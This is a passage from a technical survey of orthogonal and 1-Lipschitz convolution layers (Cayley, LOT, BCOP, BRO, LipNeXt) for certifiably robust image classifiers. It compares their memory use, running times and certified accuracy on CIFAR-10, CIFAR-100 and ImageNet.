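| 32 × 32 | 544 | 71 MB | 0.6 MB |
| 224 × 224 | 25,312 | 3.3 GB | 0.6 MB |

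Training needs several such copies, because computing the gradient requires intermediate results from the forward pass. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) count three for the Cayley layer: the transformed kernel, the inverse and the final product. Together they take about 214 MB for one layer at 32 × 32 and 10 GB at 224 × 224.

LOT needs far more memory than the Cayley layer because it must store new matrices from every step of Newton's iteration for the backward pass. Prach and colleagues count four stored matrices per frequency at each step, or 40 over ten steps. They also count all n² frequencies, since the LOT code does not use the conjugate symmetry. For 128 channels, this comes to 5.4 GB per layer at 32 × 32, about 25 times as much as the Cayley layer, and 263 GB at 224 × 224.

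These formulas leave out LOT's padding, which matters most for small images. With a 3 × 3 kernel, the padding raises the number of frequencies from 1,024 to 1,444 (41%) on a 32 × 32 image, from 64 to 196 on an 8 × 8 image, and from 16 to 100 on a 4 × 4 image.

Most image classifiers repeatedly halve the image's height and width, n, and double the number of channels, c. Without padding, each such step leaves a Fourier layer's memory, which scales as n²c², unchanged and doubles its matrix work, which scales as n²c³. BCOP orthogonalizes a fixed number of matrices whatever the image size, so its work scales as c³ and grows eightfold. Relative to BCOP, the Fourier layers therefore need the most computation near the input and less as the images shrink.

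### Kernel size and batch size

A larger kernel adds no computation to a Cayley layer. An ordinary convolution, by contrast, needs 2.8 times as many multiplications for a 5 × 5 kernel as for a 3 × 3 one, and part of BCOP's computation grows with the cube of the kernel size. A larger kernel also slows LOT, because it widens the margin of zeros. For a 32 × 32 image, going from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 enlarges the padded grid from 38 × 38 to 42 × 42, which increases the number of frequencies by 22%.

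The unitary matrices depend only on the weights, so all the images in a batch can share them. With c channels, the Cayley transform takes an inversion and a matrix product at each frequency, or about 2c³ multiplications. Applying the resulting matrix to one image takes c² multiplications per frequency. Preparing the matrices therefore takes about as many multiplications as applying them to 2c images, whatever the image size. For 128 channels this is 256 images, so preparation is half of the matrix work in the forward pass with a batch of 256, and 89% with a batch of 32.

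Newton's iteration takes three matrix products in each of its ten steps, and LOT needs one more to form VV* and another to form the final result, for 32 in total. By the same calculation, LOT's preparation takes as much computation as applying the matrices to 32c images, or 4,096 for 128 channels, so ordinary batches spread this work much less effectively. The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* suggests that larger batches could improve the computationally intensive methods, but Prach and colleagues did not test this. Smaller batches reduce LOT's memory use only slightly, since most of the memory holds matrices computed from the weights.

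A graphics processor can handle many frequencies at once. Trockman and Kolter point out that, with enough parallel hardware, the running time could grow only as n² log n + c³. Real processors have limited capacity, so how much the extra frequencies slow a layer down depends on the network and the machine.

### The 2021 timings

Trockman and Kolter found that a Cayley layer took from half as long as BCOP to four times as long, depending on the architecture. In KWLarge, their small network for certified accuracy, the Cayley version was faster than BCOP at every width. The table gives the average seconds per epoch.

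| Width | Cayley | BCOP | Reshaped kernel, Björck's iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 9.0 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| 2× | 17.5 | 53.7 | 50.2 |
| 3× | 32.3 | 136.0 | 131.4 |
| 6× | 133.4 | 1,050.6 | 1,035.0 |
| 8× | 260.3 | – | – |

The smallest networks ran on a different graphics card from the others, so the figures in the first row can be compared only with each other. At eight times the original width, BCOP needed too much time and memory to train.

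The last column suggests that the convolutions explain little of the gap in the wide networks. The reshaped-kernel method orthogonalizes only one matrix per convolution, whereas BCOP orthogonalizes several and then assembles a kernel from them. Yet at six times the width, the two differ by only 16 seconds out of more than a thousand. Both networks, unlike the Cayley network, use Björck's iteration in the fully connected layers, which hold all but a few percent of KWLarge's parameters. Much of the Cayley network's advantage therefore probably comes from faster fully connected layers. The running time of Trockman and Kolter's network with BCOP convolutions and Cayley fully connected layers could have settled the question, but they reported only its accuracy.

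The order reverses in WideResNet10-10, where an epoch took 211 seconds with Cayley layers, 109 with BCOP and 48 with ordinary circular convolutions. Replacing the Cayley fully connected layers with ordinary ones saved only about two seconds, so nearly all the extra time, 162 seconds per epoch, came from the Cayley convolutions. Trockman and Kolter attribute the reversal to convolutions with more channels on larger images. This fits the formulas, because the Cayley layer's matrix work includes the factor n² and BCOP's does not. In the smaller ResNet9, the two were close, at 44 seconds for Cayley and 48 for BCOP, against 15 for ordinary convolutions.

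In timings of single layers, the Cayley layer was faster than BCOP on small images and with large kernels. It was also faster when the numbers of input and output channels differed, in which case it inverts only a matrix whose size is the smaller of the two numbers. BCOP was faster on very large images and on fairly large images with many channels. Both were much slower than an ordinary convolution in every test.

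### Caching after training

The weights don't change after training, so a network can compute the unitary matrices once and store them, as LOT does. The original Cayley code repeats the computation for every test batch, but Prach and colleagues corrected this in their own version.

Caching removes the inversions and Newton steps but leaves the Fourier transforms of the input and output. Converting the stored matrices back into an ordinary filter would avoid these transforms, but orthogonalization usually spreads that filter over the whole image. On a 32 × 32 image, the filter has 1,024 weights per pair of channels instead of nine, so applying it directly would take about 114 times as many multiplications as a 3 × 3 convolution. Brau and colleagues call this computationally prohibitive, so the layers keep multiplying in the Fourier domain at test time.

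Prach and colleagues found a cached Cayley layer about as slow as a layer that performs two ordinary convolutions, although it needs far fewer multiplications. With 128 channels and a 32 × 32 image, applying the 544 stored matrices takes about 36 million real multiplications, and the Fourier transforms add few more, while a direct 3 × 3 convolution takes 151 million. Prach and colleagues suggest that ordinary convolutions are fast because software libraries have routines for small kernels that are up to 2.5 times faster than the standard method. Cached LOT ran at about half the speed of cached Cayley because its code uses complex Fourier transforms, while the Cayley code uses transforms for real data.

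The cached matrices also take up memory. For 128 channels and 32 × 32 images, a Cayley layer stores 71 MB, while BCOP stores a 0.6 MB kernel. LOT stores 134 MB without padding, or 189 MB on its padded grid.

Xu and colleagues compared LOT's evaluation time with that of SOC, which has to sum its exponential series again for every input. With 40 layers, LOT took 3.6 seconds and SOC 8.7. With five layers, the times were 1.4 and 2.3 seconds. They describe these figures as the time for the whole test set in one place and for a single image in another, but the whole test set is far more plausible. The LOT paper's abstract reports "only 1/3 evaluation time", which overstates the speedup for these networks as a whole but matches the time per additional layer, about 0.06 seconds with LOT and 0.18 with SOC.

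The cache is valid for only one image size. Each matrix depends on its frequency in wave cycles per pixel, and a larger image has more closely spaced frequencies. If the image grows from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels, a Cayley layer can reuse the cached matrices at 1,024 of the 4,096 frequencies and has to compute the rest. If it grows to 33 × 33 instead, the layer can reuse only one matrix.

The corresponding filter also changes with signal length. For the two-entry example kernel (1, 1/2), the central weight of the Cayley filter is 0.5 at length 4 and 0.414 at length 32. Using the old filter on a longer signal can invalidate the certificate. For example, the length-4 filter stretches some signals of length 8 by 31% when its last entry is again read as the weight of the next pixel. A BCOP kernel, by contrast, is orthogonal for signals of any size.

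Each layer in Trockman and Kolter's example code also accepts only one image size, because it computes a table of factors that centre the kernel when it receives its first image and never updates the table.

### Equal training time

A slow layer may still be worth using if the network learns more from each epoch. Prach and colleagues tested this by training each network for the same time instead of the same number of epochs. They compared the Cayley layer, LOT, BCOP and SOC with AOL, CPL and SLL, three layers that need less computation and guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 without being orthogonal. All the networks had the same design, with mostly 3 × 3 kernels, MaxMin activations and no residual connections between layers. They came in four sizes, from about 1.6 million to 100 million parameters, and each doubling of the width roughly quadrupled the parameter count.

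The time limits were 2, 10 and 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, Prach and colleagues tried 16 random pairs of learning rate and weight decay in two-hour runs. They reused the pair with the best certified accuracy on images held out from training for the longer runs.

The table gives the number of CIFAR-10 epochs that fit into two hours and the certified accuracy (%) at radius 36/255 after each time limit.

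| Layer | Parameters (millions) | Epochs in 2 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 1.6 | 356 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
| Cayley | 6.3 | 214 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Cayley | 25 | 70 | 55.8 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Cayley | 100 | 17 | 45.9 | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| LOT | 1.6 | 222 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| LOT | 6.3 | 68 | 56.4 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| LOT | 25 | 11 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 58.7 |

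As the network widens from the smallest size to the third, the time per epoch rises about fivefold for Cayley and twentyfold for LOT. In two hours, CPL, which uses ordinary convolutions, completed 836 epochs at the smallest size and 194 at the largest. BCOP completed 127 at the smallest size and 24 at the largest. It was slower than Cayley in the two smaller networks and faster in the two larger ones, so the reversal seen in 2021 appears here within a single architecture.

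The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory. It has five stages of five convolutions each, starting with 128 channels at 32 × 32 pixels. The formula for stored matrices, which does not depend on kernel size, gives 5.4 GB per convolution for Newton's iteration. This figure is the same in every stage, so all 25 convolutions together need about 134 GB.

Prach and colleagues got this network to fit by using two Newton steps instead of ten, but its accuracy was too low to include in the comparison. Some loss of accuracy is not surprising, because in a 128-channel layer that starts from the identity, LOT's rescaling sets all singular values to 0.30, and two steps raise them only to 0.61. The layer is still 1-Lipschitz, but it shortens every signal by 39%.

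At the two smaller sizes, LOT had the highest certified accuracy of all seven layers after 24 hours. It reached 64.6% with 6.3 million parameters, about the same as the best supervised result of Xu and colleagues, 64.49% with about 27 million. It did so without the residual connections that Xu and colleagues had needed. One reason may be that every convolution in this architecture has as many input channels as output channels, so every LOT layer can start from the identity. The loss functions also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

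With 25 million parameters, LOT fell to last place. It was probably still undertrained, since 24 hours allowed only about 132 epochs and its certified accuracy was four points higher than with the ten-hour limit. The tuning may also have hurt, because learning rates for this network were judged on runs of just 11 epochs. The result also partly reflects LOT's code, which, unlike the Cayley code, does not use conjugate symmetry. Using it would nearly halve LOT's matrix work and allow more epochs in the same time.

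On CIFAR-10, Cayley's best result was 61.1%, the lowest of the seven layers, while SOC reached 66.3% and CPL 65.2%. On CIFAR-100, Cayley and SLL tied for lowest at 30.5%, while LOT reached 32.5% and SOC 34.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 images, LOT had the best result, 21.9%, and Cayley reached 19.5%, ahead of BCOP and SLL. Prach and colleagues give one figure for each setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

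The effect of doing a matrix computation for each frequency was clearer on larger images. Prach and colleagues used Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, cropped to 256 × 256 pixels. After 24 hours of training, the smaller Cayley network certified 75.8% of the test images at 36/255 and the medium one 71.7%, while the best CPL network certified 82.4%. They report no result for a large Cayley network, and for LOT they report only a two-hour run of the smallest network, which reached 55.7%.

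Speed alone does not explain the ranking, since SOC and LOT were relatively slow but did well. Prach and colleagues think the main factor is how easily a layer can represent the identity. CPL, SLL and SOC can pass their input through almost unchanged, AOL and LOT start from the identity, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. The researchers suggest that MaxMin reduces the differences between images when it alternates with layers far from the identity. Smaller differences between images lead to smaller differences between scores, and so to smaller certified radii. If a layer is the identity, however, the next MaxMin receives pairs that the previous one already sorted, so it changes nothing.

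The evidence for this explanation is mixed. AOL starts from the identity but did no better than Cayley at the three smaller sizes on CIFAR-10, and LOT beat SLL at the two smaller sizes. The explanation would be easy to test on the Cayley layer, because very small weights make it almost the identity, but Prach and colleagues left the effect of initialization to future work.

Weighing speed, memory and accuracy, they recommend CPL for most purposes and SOC when computing power is plentiful. When predictions must be fast, they recommend AOL or BCOP, which need no more computation than an ordinary convolution once their kernels are cached.

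## 2023 to 2026: other maps at each frequency, and layers that leave the Fourier domain

After LOT, some researchers kept the Fourier transform and looked for better maps to apply at each frequency. Others built layers that need no matrix computation per frequency, so keeping them orthogonal takes no more computation for larger images.

### Sandwich layers

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of separate layers can give a loose bound, because the activation between two linear steps also limits how far they can stretch a signal together. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, therefore bounded two linear steps and the activation between them as one unit. Apart from a trainable rescaling of each channel, their sandwich layer computes

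y = √2·Aᵀσ(√2·Bx + b)

The activation σ, like ReLU, acts on each number separately and has a slope between 0 and 1. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. If A and B are single numbers, then A = cos φ and B = sin φ for some angle φ. The absolute value of the layer's slope is then at most |2 cos φ sin φ| = |sin 2φ|, which never exceeds 1, although either linear step alone can stretch its input by a factor of up to √2.

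Wang and Manchester obtain A and B by splitting the output of one Cayley transform, in the form that the Cayley layer uses for unequal numbers of channels. For convolutions, they apply this transform at every frequency. The activation acts on pixels, so the layer has to leave the Fourier domain and return, which takes four Fourier transforms of the image instead of two.

The sandwich layer keeps the drawbacks of the Fourier construction. *LipKernel* (2024) points out that the layer needs circular padding and that its published code accepts only images whose side length is a power of two. LipKernel's layer also uses the Cayley transform but produces an ordinary kernel, so it allows zero padding and needs no Fourier transform after training.

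On CIFAR-100, a sandwich network with 26 million parameters certifies 35.3% of the test images at radius 36/255 and 20.3% at 108/255. The 20-layer LOT network reaches 35.2% and 16.2%. These figures come from a table that Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*.

### Block reflectors

The layer that Lai and colleagues propose, called BRO for block reflector orthogonal, replaces the Cayley transform with

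W = I − 2V(V*V)⁻¹V*

At each frequency, an unconstrained kernel gives a c × r matrix V, where c is the number of channels and r is smaller than c. The columns of V must be linearly independent so that V*V is invertible.

To see that W is unitary, let P = V(V*V)⁻¹V*. Then P* = P, and

P² = V(V*V)⁻¹(V*V)(V*V)⁻¹V* = P

It follows that W*W = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

The same formula gives the eigenvalues of W. If z = Va for some vector a, then Pz = z, so Wz = −z. If z is perpendicular to every column of V, then V*z = 0, so Wz = z. These two sets of vectors are subspaces of dimension r and c − r, so W has r eigenvalues equal to −1 and c − r equal to 1. Geometrically, W reflects the channel vector. If V were square, W would be −I for every choice of weights, so r has to be smaller than c.

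A thin V also leaves a smaller matrix to invert, because V*V is only r × r. With c = 128 channels and r = 32, the layer inverts a 32 × 32 matrix at each frequency instead of a 128 × 128 one, which takes about 1/64 of the computation. The matrix products around the inverse then account for most of the layer's computation. They take about c²r multiplications, so the total falls roughly in proportion to r/c.

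A small example shows how reflections can move pixels. Take two channels and r = 1, and let the two entries of V be the filters (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). At frequency u the second entry is e^(−iθ) with θ = 2πu/4, and the formula gives

W = [ 0, −e^(iθ) ; −e^(−iθ), 0 ]

This layer swaps the two channels, reverses their signs and shifts them by one pixel in opposite directions. A second BRO layer whose filters both equal (1, 0, 0, 0) swaps the channels back and restores the signs. Together, the two layers just shift the two channels in opposite directions.

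Without activations between them, BRO layers on a circular grid cannot shift one of two channels by a pixel and leave the other in place. Each W has determinant 1 or −1 at every frequency, and so does any product of them, but a one-pixel shift of a single channel has determinant e^(−iθ). Adding a spare channel that shifts the opposite way removes this obstacle, as in the example. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal convolution, and they rely on depth and experiments to show that the networks are expressive enough.

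BRO pads and crops as LOT does, but with a narrower margin. For a 32 × 32 image and a 3 × 3 kernel, the grid is 34 × 34 instead of 38 × 38, so it has 20% fewer frequencies. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Lai and colleagues keep the margin instead of cropping it, which avoids the loss of length but makes the image grow at every layer.

### BRO compared with LOT and the Cayley layer

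By Lai and colleagues' count, computing the matrices for an n × n image takes about 4tn²c³ multiplications in LOT with t Newton steps, n²c³ in the Cayley layer and (r/c)·n²c³ in BRO. With t = 10 and r = c/2, LOT needs 80 times as many multiplications as BRO, and the Cayley layer needs twice as many as BRO.

The measured differences are smaller because training also involves a lot of other computation. In 10-layer LipConvnets on CIFAR-100, training with LOT took 3.0 times as long as with BRO in the narrowest network and 4.7 times as long in the widest. SOC took between 0.8 and 1.1 times as long as BRO to train but six to eight times as long to evaluate. On Tiny ImageNet, the two wider LOT networks ran out of memory.

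With r = c/2, BRO's four sets of stored matrices need as much memory as 2.25 sets of c × c matrices, compared with three for the Cayley layer. Lai and colleagues' count of four sets for BRO and three for Cayley makes BRO appear to need more memory because it treats all of BRO's matrices as c × c, when three of the four are smaller. The memory saving explains only part of BRO's advantage over the Cayley layer. On the same hardware, a network had room for twelve BRO convolutions, six Cayley convolutions or two LOT convolutions.

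The most direct accuracy comparison uses LiResNet with eight large fully connected layers added, as in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023). Lai and colleagues changed only the convolutions in the network's main part and trained every version on CIFAR-10 plus four million computer-generated images. The "regularized" row uses ordinary convolutions, with a training loss that keeps their Lipschitz constants small.

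| Convolution | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | At 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 52.2 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 53.3 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 |
| Regularized | 12 | 83 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| SOC | 12 | 83 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 54.1 |
| BRO | 12 | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |

BRO has the highest figures, but it leads the Cayley layer by only 0.6 points at 36/255, and its network has twice as many layers. The LOT network has about 5 million of its 59 million parameters in its two convolutions, yet it is only 1.9 points behind BRO. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from what all the networks share. The Cayley and Cholesky rows give the fairest comparison of two maps because their networks have the same number of layers and parameters. The Cayley layer leads that comparison by 1.1 points.

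The choice of r also has little effect on accuracy. In a CIFAR-100 network with 512 channels, raising r from c/8 to 3c/4 lengthened an epoch from 1.57 to 3.75 minutes, while certified accuracy at 36/255 went from 40.2% to 39.8%.

Lai and colleagues also tested whether LOT layers are orthogonal. Xu and colleagues had published only the layers' largest singular values. Lai and colleagues computed the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, which is 1 for a unitary matrix. With a standard random initialization in place of the identity, it stayed well above 1 even after 50 Newton steps, and it was also well above 1 after a few epochs of training. In exact arithmetic, 50 steps would bring any singular value above about 10⁻⁸ close to 1, so rounding errors are the likely cause. LOT layers can therefore fail to be orthogonal, but this doesn't establish that their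 Lipschitz constant exceeds 1, because the condition number doesn't measure the size of the largest singular value.

BRO has no iteration to stop early, but rounding errors can still enter through V*V, which squares the singular values of V as VV* does in LOT. These errors are less likely when V is thin. For a large random V with r = c/4, the largest singular value is about three times the smallest, whereas a random square matrix usually has one singular value close to zero.

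### Orthogonal dense layers

The second line of work avoids matrix computations at each frequency. Hu and colleagues made only the dense layers orthogonal and regularized the convolutions. Their map starts from the Cholesky decomposition VVᵀ = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and sets W = L⁻¹V. Then

WWᵀ = L⁻¹(VVᵀ)(L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹LLᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I

The Cholesky map gives the same result as the Gram–Schmidt process, which rescales the first row to length 1 and then makes each later row perpendicular to the rows before it. The order of the rows therefore matters, unlike in LOT. For V with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the Cholesky map returns the identity, while the polar factor is a rotation by about 27° that changes both rows. Solving a triangular system takes little computation, and Hu and colleagues found the map typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform.

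Their network has twelve convolutions with 512 channels, followed by eight Cholesky layers with 2,048 neurons each. It reached 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.1% certified accuracy at 36/255. The best earlier deterministic result in their comparison was 70.0% certified accuracy, from a LiResNet that also used generated images but lacked the added dense layers.

Part of that gain came from better images. Hu and colleagues used a newer image generator, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and discarded the 20% of its images that a separate classifier classified with the least confidence. That classifier had learned its features from 940 million other photographs. The certified network never trains on those photographs, but they affect which images it trains on, so its result is not directly comparable with the 2021 and 2022 figures. Lai and colleagues used images from the same source.

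Certificates for regularized convolutions depend on an estimate of each layer's largest singular value, a weakness that orthogonal convolutions avoid. The estimate usually comes from repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose. Brau and colleagues warn that this estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large.

### Explicit orthogonal kernels

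Adaptive orthogonal convolution, introduced in 2025, keeps the convolution itself orthogonal and returns to the small kernels of BCOP. For a k × k kernel with stride s, it combines two pieces:

1. a BCOP kernel of size k + 1 − s with stride 1;
2. a reshaped orthogonal kernel of size s with stride s.

The second piece is exactly orthogonal when its matrix is, because its stride equals its kernel size, which avoids the overlapping patches that usually break a reshaped kernel's orthogonality. A 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2, for example, combines two 2 × 2 kernels.

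The Orthogonium library from Boissin and colleagues can merge both pieces into one kernel and pass it to the standard convolution routine, which also handles groups and dilation. They report a running time at most 1.13 times that of a plain convolution on ImageNet, with 256 images per batch. Trockman and Kolter's wide residual network, trained on much smaller images, took more than four times as long with Cayley layers as with plain circular convolutions.

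Boissin and colleagues also redesigned the sandwich layer. They replace the Cayley step at each frequency with one adaptive orthogonal kernel that has twice the usual number of channels, and split it into A and B. The layer then computes everything on pixels. They say they made the change because the Fourier version needs complex arithmetic and because its computation grows with image size, becoming prohibitive at 224 × 224 pixels. They expect the new version to be faster but describe it as still under development.

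Orthogonium still offers the Cayley transform for dense layers, where it needs only one inverse. For convolutions, Cayley and LOT now serve mainly as points of comparison. *LipNeXt* reprints the 2025 accuracy figures for both, and the tutorial by Brau and colleagues lists them, along with BRO, as maps to apply at each frequency.

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) also uses explicit kernels, in an object detector. The detector is built mostly from reshaped orthogonal kernels, with adaptive orthogonal convolution for the one layer with dilation. After adversarial training, its detection scores under unfamiliar attacks were up to 15 points higher than those of an ordinary detector trained the same way. The part that predicts the boxes has no Lipschitz constraint, and the detector does not provide certificates.

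### LipNeXt: pixel shifts and direct updates

The Cayley layer, LOT and BRO all compute their unitary matrices from unconstrained weights, and training has to differentiate through that computation. *LipNeXt* stores an orthogonal matrix Q and updates it directly:

Q ← Q·exp(Δ)

Here Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Its exponential is orthogonal, so Q remains orthogonal. SOC computes the whole layer from the exponential series, so it needs many terms, but a single training step is usually small enough for two to four terms after the identity. If the norm of Δ is 1 or more, LipNeXt computes the full exponential.

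When the norm of Δ is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses the shortened series I + Δ + Δ²/2, which introduces a small error. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives I + Δ⁴/4, so each update can stretch some directions by up to about two parts in ten million. These errors never cancel, because every such update stretches. LipNeXt therefore replaces Q with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch. This matrix is the polar factor, which LOT approximates in every forward pass during training. Omitting the end-of-epoch correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

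These updates work on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt avoids this problem by separating spatial shifts from channel mixing. In each block, an orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at every pixel. The block then shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions, leaves the rest in place and applies Rᵀ. A second orthogonal matrix and an activation follow.

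The shift between R and Rᵀ is an orthogonal circular convolution, although *LipNeXt* describes this design as convolution-free. The shift splits the channel vector into five perpendicular parts and moves each by a different amount. BCOP's basic piece works the same way with two parts. The shift's matrix at each frequency is unitary, but the layer never has to compute these matrices.

*LipNeXt* justifies the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel circular convolution preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem is false as stated, because the Cayley filter (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is orthogonal on a ring of four pixels and has four nonzero entries. The proof derives an inequality that any number of entries can satisfy, then treats it as an equality. The conclusion still holds for a k × k kernel if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels high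 and wide. In one dimension, a filter with several nonzero entries would then overlap at only one pixel with its copy shifted by the distance between the first and last of them. Orthogonality requires the inner product of the two to be zero, but it would equal the product of those two entries, which cannot be zero. The theorem is therefore correct for 3 × 3 kernels on images of at least 5 × 5 pixels, and the error does not affect LipNeXt's certificates.

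LOT's results left open whether zero padding helps because it separates opposite edges or because it reveals where a pixel lies. A padding experiment with LipNeXt bears on this question. Without any other position information, the network certified 72.1% of the CIFAR-10 images at 36/255 with circular shifts and 72.4% with zero padding. When a learned value for each position was added to the input of every block, circular shifts did better, at 73.2% compared with 72.6% for zero padding. This suggests that position information accounts for some of the benefit of padding, although the differences are small and LipNeXt is a different kind of network from LOT's.

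LipNeXt also runs well on current hardware because it needs only real matrix products and shifts. It trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, whereas the complex numbers in a Fourier layer take 64 bits each in standard software. On eight H100 graphics cards, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, and a BRO network with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. Brau and colleagues caution that low precision makes the Lipschitz bound depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A bfloat16 number can be off by about 0.4%, while Trockman and Kolter measured a deviation of only 0.001% for Cayley layers in 32-bit arithmetic.

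### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

As of late 2026, the highest deterministic certified accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 is 81.7%, from a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters trained with generated images. Without generated images, the highest is 73.2%, from a LipNeXt network half that size.

| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) |
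|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, triple-width KWLarge | 2021 | 21 | no | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| LOT, 20 layers | 2022 | 18 | no | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| LiResNet with dense layers | 2023 | 83 | no | 81.0 | 69.8 |
| BRO | 2025 | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| Cayley in LiResNet | 2025 | 68 | yes | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| BRO | 2025 | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
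| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |

The record is 20.3 points above the 2021 Cayley result. The Cayley layer gained 16.3 of those points, so most of the progress did not require a different map.

Generated images make the largest single difference. They added 8.3 points to LiResNet, 7.7 to the BRO network and 6.0 to the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. Model size makes the next largest difference. Without generated images, LipNeXt gained 2.0 points when it grew from 64 to 256 million parameters. Increasing the size further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. With generated images, doubling the size to 512 million parameters added another 2.5 points.

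The loss function has a smaller effect at this radius. Lai and colleagues trained BRO with a loss called logit annealing:

loss = −T·(1 − p)^β · log p

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the true class after the loss subtracts 2 from that class's score and divides all scores by T = 0.75. The subtraction rewards wide margins, as in earlier losses. The factor (1 − p)^β, with β = 5, reduces the loss on images that already have wide margins, so training concentrates on the others. This loss raised the BRO network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.2% to 70.6% but lowered it at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%.

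Changing only the convolutions makes a similarly small difference. In LiResNet with the same loss and generated images, certified accuracy was 0.2 points higher with BRO than with regularized convolutions. At about the same size and without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is higher than BRO's by 0.6 points at 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255, but the two also differ in their losses and in the rest of the network.

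The layer matters somewhat more on ImageNet. Lai and colleagues started from a LiResNet that certified 35.3% of images at 36/255 and changed one component at a time. The new loss raised the figure to 36.6%, a different pooling step to 37.1% and BRO convolutions to 37.6%. Adding two million generated images raised it to 40.7%. LipNeXt reached 41.2% without generated images, but with two billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the BRO network.
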